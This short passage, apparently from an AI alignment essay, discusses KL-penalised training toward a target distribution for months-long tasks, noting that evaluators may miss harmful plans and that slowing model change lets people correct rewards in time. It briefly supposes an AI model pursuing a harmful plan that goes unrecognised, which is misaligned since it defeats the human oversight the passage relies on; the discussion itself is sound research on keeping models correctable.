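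That condition is hard to meet when a task lasts months. Sampling from the target takes far more compute, a decision's results may appear much later, and an evaluator may not recognise a harmful plan. The base model may also produce few examples of competent behaviour to reweight. For such tasks, learning to judge behaviour reliably seems more urgent than choosing a better formula for the target. A KL penalty can still help by slowing the model's change enough for people to correct the reward as new behaviour appears. Each correction changes the target, and the approach depends on people noticing errors before the model's actions do lasting harm.
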